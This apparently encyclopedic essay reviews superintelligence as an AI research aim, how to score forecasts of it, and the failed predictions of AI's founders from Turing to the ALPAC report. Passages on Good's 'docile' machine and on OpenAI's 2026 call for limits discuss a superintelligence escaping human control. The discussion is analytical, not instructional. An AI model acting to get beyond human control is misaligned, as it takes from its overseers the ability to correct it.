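# Superintelligence as a research goal: researchers' optimism and its record

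## Superintelligence as an aim, and how forecasts of it are judged

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Nobody has built it yet, but researchers have discussed doing so since the early 1950s. Some have made it their working goal, and many have predicted when it would arrive. The field's founders predicted when machines would match human ability, but those dates passed without such machines. Since about 2020, AI has mostly reached measured milestones sooner than forecasters expected. The early record is a reason to doubt a researcher who says in 2026 that superintelligence is a few years off, while the recent record is a reason to take the forecast seriously.

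The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. A program that beats everyone at chess falls well short of this. Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but they are not intellects, and they do many things worse than one human brain does, such as holding a real-time conversation. Some recent definitions are more demanding. According to Tiwari (2026), in *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI*, an OpenAI policy report described systems that outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them.

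Human-level AI matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Companies and journalists more often use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), but not always with the same meaning. Fortune (2025) explains it as AI that can understand, learn and perform any intellectual task that a human can. OpenAI's charter sets a lower bar, requiring systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) of the research organisation RAND point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that OpenAI's wording does not specify which tasks count or what "most" means.

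Surveys of AI researchers use two further terms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor is reached when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

### From matching people to surpassing them

The first aim was to match people. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". He proposed programming something like a child's mind, with little built into it, and then educating it, rather than writing an adult mind line by line. A year later he went further, and thought it probable that once machine thinking had started, "it would not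 take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012).

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, developed Turing's remark into an argument. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed the first one, it should be able to design a better one, which could then design one better still, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

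This argument starts from a machine far above human level. A claim about cost connects it to the older aim of human-level AI. The engineer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but replied that anyone who could build one could fairly probably have an ultraintelligent machine "at double the cost". An earlier essay explains the reasoning more clearly. Good (1962) observed that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and that only a million of those years went into the human form. On this view, the hard part is getting as far as a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, but "the baby Newton and better" would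 cost only a small percentage more than that. If that is right, superintelligence is a short step beyond human-level AI, and a researcher who aims for human-level AI is more or less aiming for superintelligence as well.

The first step in Good's loop, in which a machine designs a better one, is hard to fault unless such machines are already close to some ceiling. But Good goes too far in saying that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because the premises don't fix how large each improvement is or how long it takes. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the improvements would go on forever, but their total would never reach twice the first one. Sarma and colleagues describe a present-day position along these lines. Its holders think a decade or more might separate AI that can do all of AI research from superintelligent AI, because returns on better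 algorithms diminish or because the real constraints are hardware, data and theoretical insight. Their opponents answer that very capable systems would find ways around such constraints. The evolutionary argument is weaker than the argument from the loop. The time evolution spent on a stage is a poor guide to how hard that stage is for engineers, and machines that beat grandmasters at chess long before they could tidy a room did not gain their abilities in the order evolution did.

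The argument also contains no date. Good supplied dates separately, and moved them later as the years went by.

Good suggested, partly in fun, that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times the value of John Maynard Keynes to the world, which an economist had put at 100,000 million pounds or more. He added that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine might save the human race or make it redundant. The paper nonetheless opens by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early.

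### A declared programme and its opponents

Good complained that hardly anyone outside science fiction took up the point about self-improvement. That stayed true of most AI researchers for a long time, as they worked toward much narrower goals. Then companies began to put the larger aim in their founding documents. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the stated purpose of solving intelligence, and Legg had already written a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* reports that chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reaffirmed that commitment in 2026.

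These statements were about general or human-level intelligence. Within a few years, companies were naming themselves or their divisions after superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and announced that a safe superintelligence would be its only goal and product. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg put Meta's AI work under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Choosing a name or stating a purpose takes little commitment, but these examples show that a large company could now tell investors and recruits it was trying to build superintelligence.

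Organised opposition followed quickly. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) notes that many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building, in the coming decade, AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists among the supporters Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems, and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The AI Safety Newsletter later counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described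 superintelligence much as an AI company might, as "a concrete engineering goal for the coming decade".

A year later, two of OpenAI's leaders expressed some of the opponents' worry. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a post on November 30, 2026, which Faisal (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control of its own future. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system, one whose goals match ours, could be beyond control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Good had hoped that a docile machine would explain how to control it, but Altman and Brockman doubt that docility is enough.

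OpenAI did not drop the aim of building superintelligence. Its post *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises the proposal as an agreement among laboratories to limit how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a ban that ends only with agreement from outside the laboratories. The two positions remain far apart, though both allow that superintelligence might be better left unbuilt.

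### Three kinds of optimism

An optimist about superintelligence may believe that people can build it, that they will build it soon, or that the result will be good. Writers often treat these beliefs as one, which causes confusion because a person can hold one without holding all three.

Many signatories of the 2025 statement are pessimistic about the outcome but, in the sense that matters for forecasting, optimistic about the date, since a ban on superintelligence has little urgency for someone who thinks it impossible or centuries away. In the television remark, Bowden assumed that a human-level machine was possible but questioned whether anyone should bother to build one. Good, as Muehlhauser (2016) notes, thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but admitted that its value might be negative.

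Different evidence bears on each belief. One working superintelligence would prove that people can build it, but missed deadlines could never prove that they can't. A belief about timing can be shown to be wrong once the predicted date passes. Whether the outcome will be good depends on control and politics, and a record of dates is almost no evidence about either. The forecasting record is therefore evidence mainly about timing, and more loosely about whether the goal is achievable at all.

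The aim of building superintelligence can also influence forecasts of when it will arrive. People who need money and colleagues to build something have a reason to say that it is close. Their forecast may still be true, and making it may even help it come true. Sarma and colleagues observe that optimistic forecasts bring in funding and talent, which may speed up the work. Their example is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, which began as an observation and became a schedule that the whole industry tried to keep. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The effect can also reverse. When results disappoint, funders and researchers may leave the field for years, a period historians call an AI winter.

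### How to judge a forecast

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. Its forecast horizon is the number of years between when the forecast is made and the date it gives. Careful forecasters assign probabilities to many different years, and the usual summary is the median date, by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will have reached that level. A group's median date is the middle one of its members' answers.

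Turing's 1950 prediction is still a good model of how to make a forecast, because it has a time frame, a test and a pass mark. The test was the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts written questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He added that the only really satisfactory support for this view would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

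No program could pass Turing's test by the end of the twentieth century. In 2025, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reported that interrogators in five-minute games took the best model for the human 73 percent of the time. Turing was right that people could build such a machine, but it took about 25 years longer than he predicted.

Turing gave the arithmetic behind his forecast. The program would need perhaps a billion binary digits of storage, and one person could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish it. This is an example of the inside view, which means judging a case by its own details and mechanisms. Taking the outside view means judging it by how similar cases turned out, for instance how often earlier forecasts of thinking machines came true. In 1950 there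 were hardly any such forecasts to check. Much of the disagreement over dates in 2026 is about whether the long record built up since then should count for more than the details of current progress.

Most forecasts are much vaguer than Turing's. At a summit in India in 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*, Altman said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity "could" sit inside data centres than outside them. Nobody has a unit for measuring intellectual capacity, and "could" is compatible with any outcome. Even after 2028, there will be no agreed way to resolve the forecast, meaning to settle whether it came true, so it cannot be wrong.

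Even with careful definitions, forecasts can be hard to interpret. HLMI and full automation of labor sound nearly the same, yet Sarma and colleagues report that when Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about both in 2023, the median dates were 2047 and 2116. Forecasting websites, where many people post probabilities on the same question, avoid the vagueness by stating exactly what counts as a yes. The resulting target is narrower than what most people mean by AGI, and probably has an earlier date. Forecasters may also mean different events, such as the first working system in a laboratory, its widespread use, or its effects on the economy. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

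Once questions have clear answers, the probabilities can be scored. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70 percent of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent chance will happen. A single forecast can't show calibration. An event given a 30 percent chance can happen without the forecast being mistaken, since such events should happen three times in ten. Forecasting skill also requires more than calibration. A forecaster who knows only that half of all such questions end in a yes, and so says 50 percent every time, is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

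The Brier score catches more of this. It is the squared gap between the stated probability, *p*, and the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Suppose Ana gives an 80 percent chance that an AI system will win a certain programming contest this year, and Ben gives 30 percent. If the system wins, Ana scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Ben scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If it loses, Ana scores 0.64 and Ben scores 0.09. Answering 50 percent to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 did worse than someone who gave that answer every time.

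The error is squared so that forecasters do best by stating exactly what they believe. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* can expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term comes from luck, and no forecaster can reduce it. The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters who exaggerate in either direction should expect a worse score.

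A forecast that superintelligence will arrive by a given date can't be called wrong until that date has passed. Bostrom's 1998 paper outlined the case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century, which means by about the end of 2033. In December 2026 that forecast is neither right nor wrong, so it is too early to count it as a failure. A median date is hard to judge even after it has passed, because a forecaster whose median is 2040 gives a probability of one half to arrival after 2040. The earlier part of such a forecast can be scored, but the score teaches us very little. If superintelligence does not arrive by the end of 2026, someone who gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by then will score 0.01, and someone who gave it 1 percent will score 0.0001. Both scores look excellent, even though the first forecaster thought arrival ten times as likely as the second did.

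No forecast of superintelligence has yet come true. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman and Elon Musk both said in July 2026 that we are in the singularity, a loose name for the point at which technology outruns human ability. But in the November post OpenAI still wrote of looking "ahead to superintelligence", and no laboratory has shown a system that meets Bostrom's definition. Until superintelligence arrives, every forecast of its arrival whose date has passed will have been wrong. This will be true whether it arrives in 2030 or never, so the failures alone don't show whether or when it will arrive. They do count against the people who were confident of dates now past, and against the reasoning behind their confidence.

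To build a record that can include successes as well as failures, researchers have to score forecasts of smaller things, such as a result on a particular test or a rise in the task time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes half the time. These questions resolve within a year or two. The people who answer them include superforecasters, selected for proven accuracy on short-term, mostly geopolitical questions, and AI researchers, who know the technology but have seldom had their predictions scored. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term questions may not carry over to AGI, and they find no empirical basis for deciding which group's expertise should count for more.

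## What the founders of AI predicted, 1956 to 1973

Several founders of AI research predicted that machines would match people within a few decades, although they had only a handful of working programs and no record of earlier forecasts to check theirs against. Later writers quote these predictions as examples of expert overconfidence, and most of them are. But some are more modest in context, and a journalist may have invented the most extreme one.

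### The Dartmouth proposal

AI got its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in the summer of 1956. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) requested the money for it. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky were young mathematicians, Nathaniel Rochester designed computers at IBM, and Claude Shannon had founded information theory. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They predicted that ten well-chosen people could make "a significant advance" toward at least one of these goals in a summer.

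That forecast covers about a year and gives no date for human-level AI. It also needed little progress to come true, and the summer barely produced that much. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy (1987) recalled that the Rockefeller Foundation gave half of the $15,000 requested, that some guests never came, and that most of the others came only for short visits. He added, "There was no real joint work." Only two projects had results from actual programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw had a program that proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel had one that learned to play checkers. McCarthy did get a way of handling lists of symbols from Newell's team, and he later built it into Lisp, which became the main programming language of AI research.

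Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat the proposal as a forecast that went spectacularly wrong, because all the tasks it listed proved far harder than its writers thought. The proposal promised only an advance, so this judgement is a little unfair to its wording, though fair to what the organisers hoped for. Muehlhauser quotes McCarthy as saying at a 2006 conference that the workshop fell short of expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

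### Simon's ten years and twenty years

Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, was much more specific. On November 14, 1957, he spoke at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. The talk, published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*, contained four predictions, all for "within ten years", or by late 1967. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints them.

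Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's clearest prediction, made in 1957, was that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match forty years later, in 1997. Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within the same ten years. AI systems have since done so, but decades late.

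The prediction about music is impossible to settle, because Simon and Newell did not specify how many critics, or which ones, would have to accept a computer's music as having "considerable aesthetic value". A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and a judge whom Simon considered competent had found the results aesthetically interesting, so on a generous reading the prediction had almost come true before Simon made it. The last of the four predictions was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs. Many psychologists took up computer models of the mind, but such models never made up most of the field's theories.

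Simon's most ambitious claim in the talk was that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. This is plainly optimistic about human-level AI, but Simon gave no date by which to check it.

Simon made a similar prediction in 1960, this time with a date, in a paper on whether machines would manage the corporation. Technologically, he wrote, machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". This may be the most quoted early AI forecast, but it is usually quoted without its context. Simon was using the economic doctrine of comparative advantage to work out which jobs people would still hold in 1980. If a machine can do the bookkeeping of ten people or the digging of two, an employer with only a few machines does best to have them keep the books while people dig,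 even though the machines are better at both. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work in rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving that nobody had reduced to a routine, and in face-to-face service.

Muehlhauser correctly concludes from this passage that Simon may not have meant HLMI, but the doctrine of comparative advantage doesn't establish this, because people can keep a comparative advantage in digging even when machines dig better. Simon's forecast differs from HLMI because he claimed only that machines would be able to do the work, not that they would do it more cheaply than people. Even this weaker claim was wrong by a wide margin, since the machines of 1980 could not do most jobs at any price.

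Simon's economic forecast about occupations was more accurate than his predictions about AI. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, reads it as an early vision of the machine-aided production and management of the late twentieth century. Langlois argues that machines take over well-defined tasks, while people keep those that require judgment in ambiguous situations or ordinary perception and movement.

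### Minsky and McCarthy

Minsky's published forecasts were vaguer than Simon's. In 1961, aged 33, he said he was very optimistic and that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016, before any machine had done so, but the forecast cannot be wrong because he said only that machines "may" do it.

In 1967 Minsky dropped his earlier hedge. "Within a generation, I am convinced," he wrote, "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines, and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline was between 1992 and 1997. There is no agreed list of the compartments of intellect, but by any reasonable count most were still beyond machines by then. In 1997 a machine could beat Kasparov at chess, but none could hold an ordinary conversation or reliably follow a children's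 story. This is the best example of a founder's failed long-range forecast because Minsky wrote it himself, said he was convinced and gave a rough date.

The evidence about McCarthy is weaker. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that when McCarthy started his AI group at Stanford in 1963, he had what then seemed a plausible aim, to produce a fully intelligent machine within ten years. That would mean by 1973, but this is a secondhand account written 25 years later. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that it would take five to 500 years. That range, 1982 to 2477, is so wide that it could hardly be wrong, but it does show that McCarthy did not know how long AI would take.

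### Good's moving date

I. J. Good, who originated the argument for an intelligence explosion, gave four forecasts in eleven years. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), based on a lecture at IBM the previous December, he guessed that developing "a really useful" artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. The guess was conditional on somebody building such a brain within a hundred years, which he thought "odds on", meaning more likely than not. The condition makes the forecast weaker than it looks. If Good put the chance of success within the century at 60 percent, for example, and treated 20 years as the midpoint, he was giving only a 30 percent chance of an artificial brain by 1979.

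In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) gave 1978 as the date for machines that would set off explosive progress in science. He estimated the cost at 500 million dollars, give or take a factor of ten, and added that his expectations might be wrong. In his 1965 paper, he put the probability of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century above one half. In the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) predicted it "within a few decades", and Muehlhauser found a more specific estimate in the text, "c. 1994 ± 10".

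| Year of forecast | What Good expected | Date | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain, if anyone builds one within 100 years | About 1979 (1972 to 1989) | 20 years (13 to 30) |
| 1962 | Machines that design better machines | 1978 | 16 years |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | By the end of 2000 | Up to 35 years |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994 (1984 to 2004) | 24 years (14 to 34) |

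Good's 1965 forecast is consistent with his 1962 one, since anyone who expects a machine in 1978 will also think it more probable than not by 2000. By 1970, however, he had moved the date from 1978 to 1994, so the expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24. The targets differ somewhat from one forecast to the next, but this explains little of the change, because Good expected very little time to pass between the first useful artificial brain and a great many exceedingly good ones.

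Good's reasons in 1959 concerned whether people could build an artificial brain, but they gave no basis for predicting 20 years rather than 40, which helps explain why the date could move so easily. He thought the number of neurons in the brain was discouraging, but that electronic parts might be a million times as fast within ten years, that evolution was "extremely wasteful and blind" compared with an engineer, and that computers had already simulated some intelligent behaviour.

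Good misjudged by decades when the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive, but he was much better at predicting how it would work. In 1965 he expected that it would probably use a very large artificial neural network, learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement, and have high linguistic ability. The leading AI systems of 2026 fit this description, though they don't need the microminiature radio transmitters he suggested for connecting the artificial neurons.

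### The *Life* magazine quotation

The shortest forecast from the period is attributed to Minsky, who said he never made it. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It reported that Minsky had told Darrach "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Within months of beginning to educate itself it would reach genius level, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable". Other researchers thought Minsky's timetable a little wishful, and a common reply was "give us 15 years". These forecasts imply dates of 1973 to 1978 for Minsky and 1985 for the others.

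Minsky immediately denied the quotation. Histories of the field cited by Muehlhauser report that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". He said he had believed in "realism" at the time, in line with McCarthy's comment that hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to four hundred years.

Darrach made enough other mistakes that the denial is believable. He misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment, could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to the historian Daniel Crevier it could barely get along a straight corridor. He expected a chess program called Mac Hack to "master the masters" in four or five years. The article opens with Darrach watching Shakey roll down a hallway, find a ramp and use it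 to push a block off a platform, but Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said the team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything to him.

The denial also has weaknesses. In 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal, and the earliest evidence he could find of Minsky endorsing McCarthy's wide range dates from 1981. Darrach may have exaggerated something Minsky did say in 1970. But a disputed quotation from an unreliable reporter doesn't establish what Minsky believed, so the case against his forecasting has to rest on his 1967 prediction.

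The "15 years" remark comes from the same reporter, who named no one as its source. It also fits badly with a 1972 survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie, in which only about a quarter of computer scientists in or near the field expected adult human-level machines within 20 years. The article is still good evidence of what *Life* told its readers in 1970, and so of the hopes that the field later failed to meet.

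### Why the founders were confident

The early programs worked, and some were surprising. National Academies Press' *Allen Newell* dates the first, the Logic Theorist, to December 1955, when Newell and Simon conceived a program to prove theorems in elementary logic. It used heuristics, rules of thumb for finding a promising path without trying every possibility, whereas earlier programs had mostly carried out fixed procedures that were certain to reach an answer. The Logic Theorist and its successor, the General Problem Solver, used heuristics borrowed from people, according to This Could Be Important's *Allen Newell*. The programs looked for steps that would bring the goal closer, worked backward from the goal, and set smaller goals along the way.

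Good's favourite example was a program's proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The program only had to show that the triangle matches its own mirror image. Good thought some of these proofs were better than any the programmers would have found themselves. Simon told his audience in Pittsburgh about other programs that recognised letters, designed small electric motors and played "a pretty fair game of checkers". He also warned that successful examples were "still very few".

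The founders expected success in a few areas to spread to others because many of them believed that intelligence rests on a small number of general principles. They thought they could find these principles by studying chess, or almost anything else, and then apply them to everything. Human chess players were evidence against this. As the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck later observed, some brilliant players are unexceptional at everything else, and many brilliant people play chess badly. Deep Blue confirmed the point in 1997, when it beat the world chess champion but could not have played checkers without new programming.

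The founders also assumed that whatever is hard for people would be hard for machines. Computers were already doing long calculations that only highly skilled people could do, so handling ordinary English did not look like a serious obstacle. Armstrong and colleagues point out that researchers had not yet recognised what was later called Moravec's paradox: abstract reasoning needs rather little computation, while seeing and moving, which toddlers can do, need an enormous amount.

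The founders also believed that the computers of the day were nearly good enough. The Dartmouth proposal names the inability to write good programs, rather than a lack of machine capacity, as the major obstacle. The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had a memory of 73,728 bits, or about nine kilobytes. Armstrong and colleagues note that anyone who thought such machines might come close to human thought was assuming that most of the brain's processing is wasted.

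The early successes then failed to extend to larger problems. A program that searches for a proof or a chess move has to explore a tree of possibilities. With 30 choices at every step, there are 900 sequences of two steps and 729 million sequences of six. A computer ten times as fast can't search even one full step further ahead in the same time. Heuristics prune the tree, but unless they are extremely good it still grows exponentially, and rules that worked on a toy problem often gave too little guidance on a real one. McCarthy and colleagues knew in 1955 that trying every solution was inefficient, but they could not know how much heuristics would help.

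When Danny Hillis first visited the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1974, he found it growing explosively and wondered whether general intelligence could be far off. By the time he returned as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that". According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), after the early success of his programs, Newell concentrated increasingly on the limitations and inflexibility that kept them from becoming a general theory of the mind. By the early to mid-1970s, as governments began to cut funds, most AI researchers had come to realise how difficult human-level AI was likely to be.

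### The doubters

Some people expected progress to be slow, including Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal. At a panel discussion in 1961, he agreed that a computer can in principle imitate any other machine, including the brain, if the brain is a machine. But he said the imitation might be extremely slow, and somebody would first have to describe the brain exactly, which nobody could do. He also doubted that the computers of the day were the right kind of machine. They did one small operation at a time and could fail because of a single wrong connection, while the brain works on many things at once and survives the loss of many parts. He thought pattern recognition and translation might need a computer in which large groups of components perform a function together, and that inventing one would take "very penetrating insights". In 1963 he wrote that the problem of machines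 smarter than people was "a long way in the future" and might never arise.

Shannon expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, and observed that predictions about technology are more often too conservative than too bold. But he distinguished between the machines that existed, the ones in laboratories and the ones that people imagined, and he did not treat success with one kind as success with the next.

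John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, spoke at the same event and began by admitting that he was no expert on computers. After he described the limits of current programs, McCarthy objected that his picture was "static" and rested on practices that were already becoming obsolete. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted" and answered point by point. Minsky then offered some bets. He thought that an IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. He also thought it possible, though he doubted it, that with more memory it could be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas. "These are nice bets," said Pierce, "but how long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as a 704.

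Other objections were much worse. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in a 1961 book that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out machine intelligence. The theorem says that any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. But human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, and Taube never explained why a machine could not be. He also argued that translation requires intuition and that computers can't have intuition, and he supported the second claim mainly with Gödel's theorem again. Someone who read only Taube might reasonably have concluded that the critics had no good arguments.

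The best critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND in 1965. He saw a repeated cycle in the field's short history, in which early success led to grand claims, then unexpected difficulty and disappointment. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would end the same way and that good chess programs were still far off. He argued that people don't think as the programs did. They recognise objects largely by unconscious processes and use context to understand ambiguous sentences, whereas a program that follows explicit rules has no comparable way to tell which facts matter. Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions "astoundingly prescient" and stress that he was often right for the right reasons.

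Dreyfus was right about the methods of 1965, but he was too sure of himself and wrongly extended his verdict to digital computers in general. He suggested that computers might be near the limit of their abilities, and concluded that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines. In the long run, he thought, people should consider "non-digital automata". Digital computers later beat everyone at chess and translated ordinary text, and the neural networks that handle ambiguous language today also run on them. Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus by reading "digital computer" as careless shorthand for a computer programmed with the rule-based methods of the time, and other passages in Dreyfus's report support this reading. Armstrong and colleagues think the original text clearly implies a limit on AI progress, and the line about non-digital automata favours their reading.

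There may have been many more doubters than the record shows. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI papers contain no forecast of how fast the field would progress, and that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. Some published forecasts were more careful than Simon's. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote in 1960 that an Air Force study group did not expect machines alone to do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left, by his estimate, five years to develop close cooperation between people and computers and 15 years to use it, but he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

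### Whether a careful outsider could have known better

Muehlhauser considered what he would have believed at the time. He thinks he might well have accepted the optimists' view if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people such as Simon and Minsky. If he had spent more than 40 hours on it with a serious aim, such as advising a large funder, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce, especially after Dreyfus's report appeared. He admits that he can't read the report as someone in 1965 would have, because he knows what happened next. An outsider then also had less reason to distrust experts, because most of the research showing how badly they forecast came later.

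Armstrong and colleagues are less hopeful. The Dartmouth organisers had built computers and developed theories of computing, had broken their problem into parts, and knew of several difficulties in advance. Dreyfus was an outsider who contradicted them in an insulting tone. By every reasonable measure the organisers should have been the more reliable forecasters, but Dreyfus was right about the following decades. Trusting outsiders blindly would have been no better, since most of them are wrong too.

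The two verdicts differ partly because they depend on different methods. An outsider who compared credentials would have sided with Simon and Minsky, but one who asked how a theorem prover would lead to a machine that can do any job, and why that should take 20 years, would have found very little explanation. Asking those questions would not have produced a better date, and Dreyfus went wrong when he tried to replace the founders' confidence with his own. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait, and told the panel that he did not know what was going to happen.

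## Expert systems and forecasts from computing power, 1973 to 2012

John Pierce, who had asked Minsky in 1961 how long he would have to wait, became chairman of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in 1964. The Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had paid for research on machine translation for about ten years, and they wanted the committee's advice on whether to continue.

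### Two reports and the money they ended

Hutchins (1996) recounts in *ALPAC* that the committee considered only whether machines could help the government read Russian documents faster, better or more cheaply. It concluded that they could not, and that no useful machine translation of general scientific text was in prospect. After eight years of work, a project at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. The government also had no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 a month.

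The committee also compared recent output with twelve sentences from a 1954 demonstration and found the older sentences more readable. Hutchins objects, fairly, that programmers had built the demonstration to handle a restricted set of sentences, while the later systems had to translate text that nobody had prepared. This difference also explains why the demonstration was such a poor guide to progress, and why the committee called early results of this kind "deceptively encouraging".

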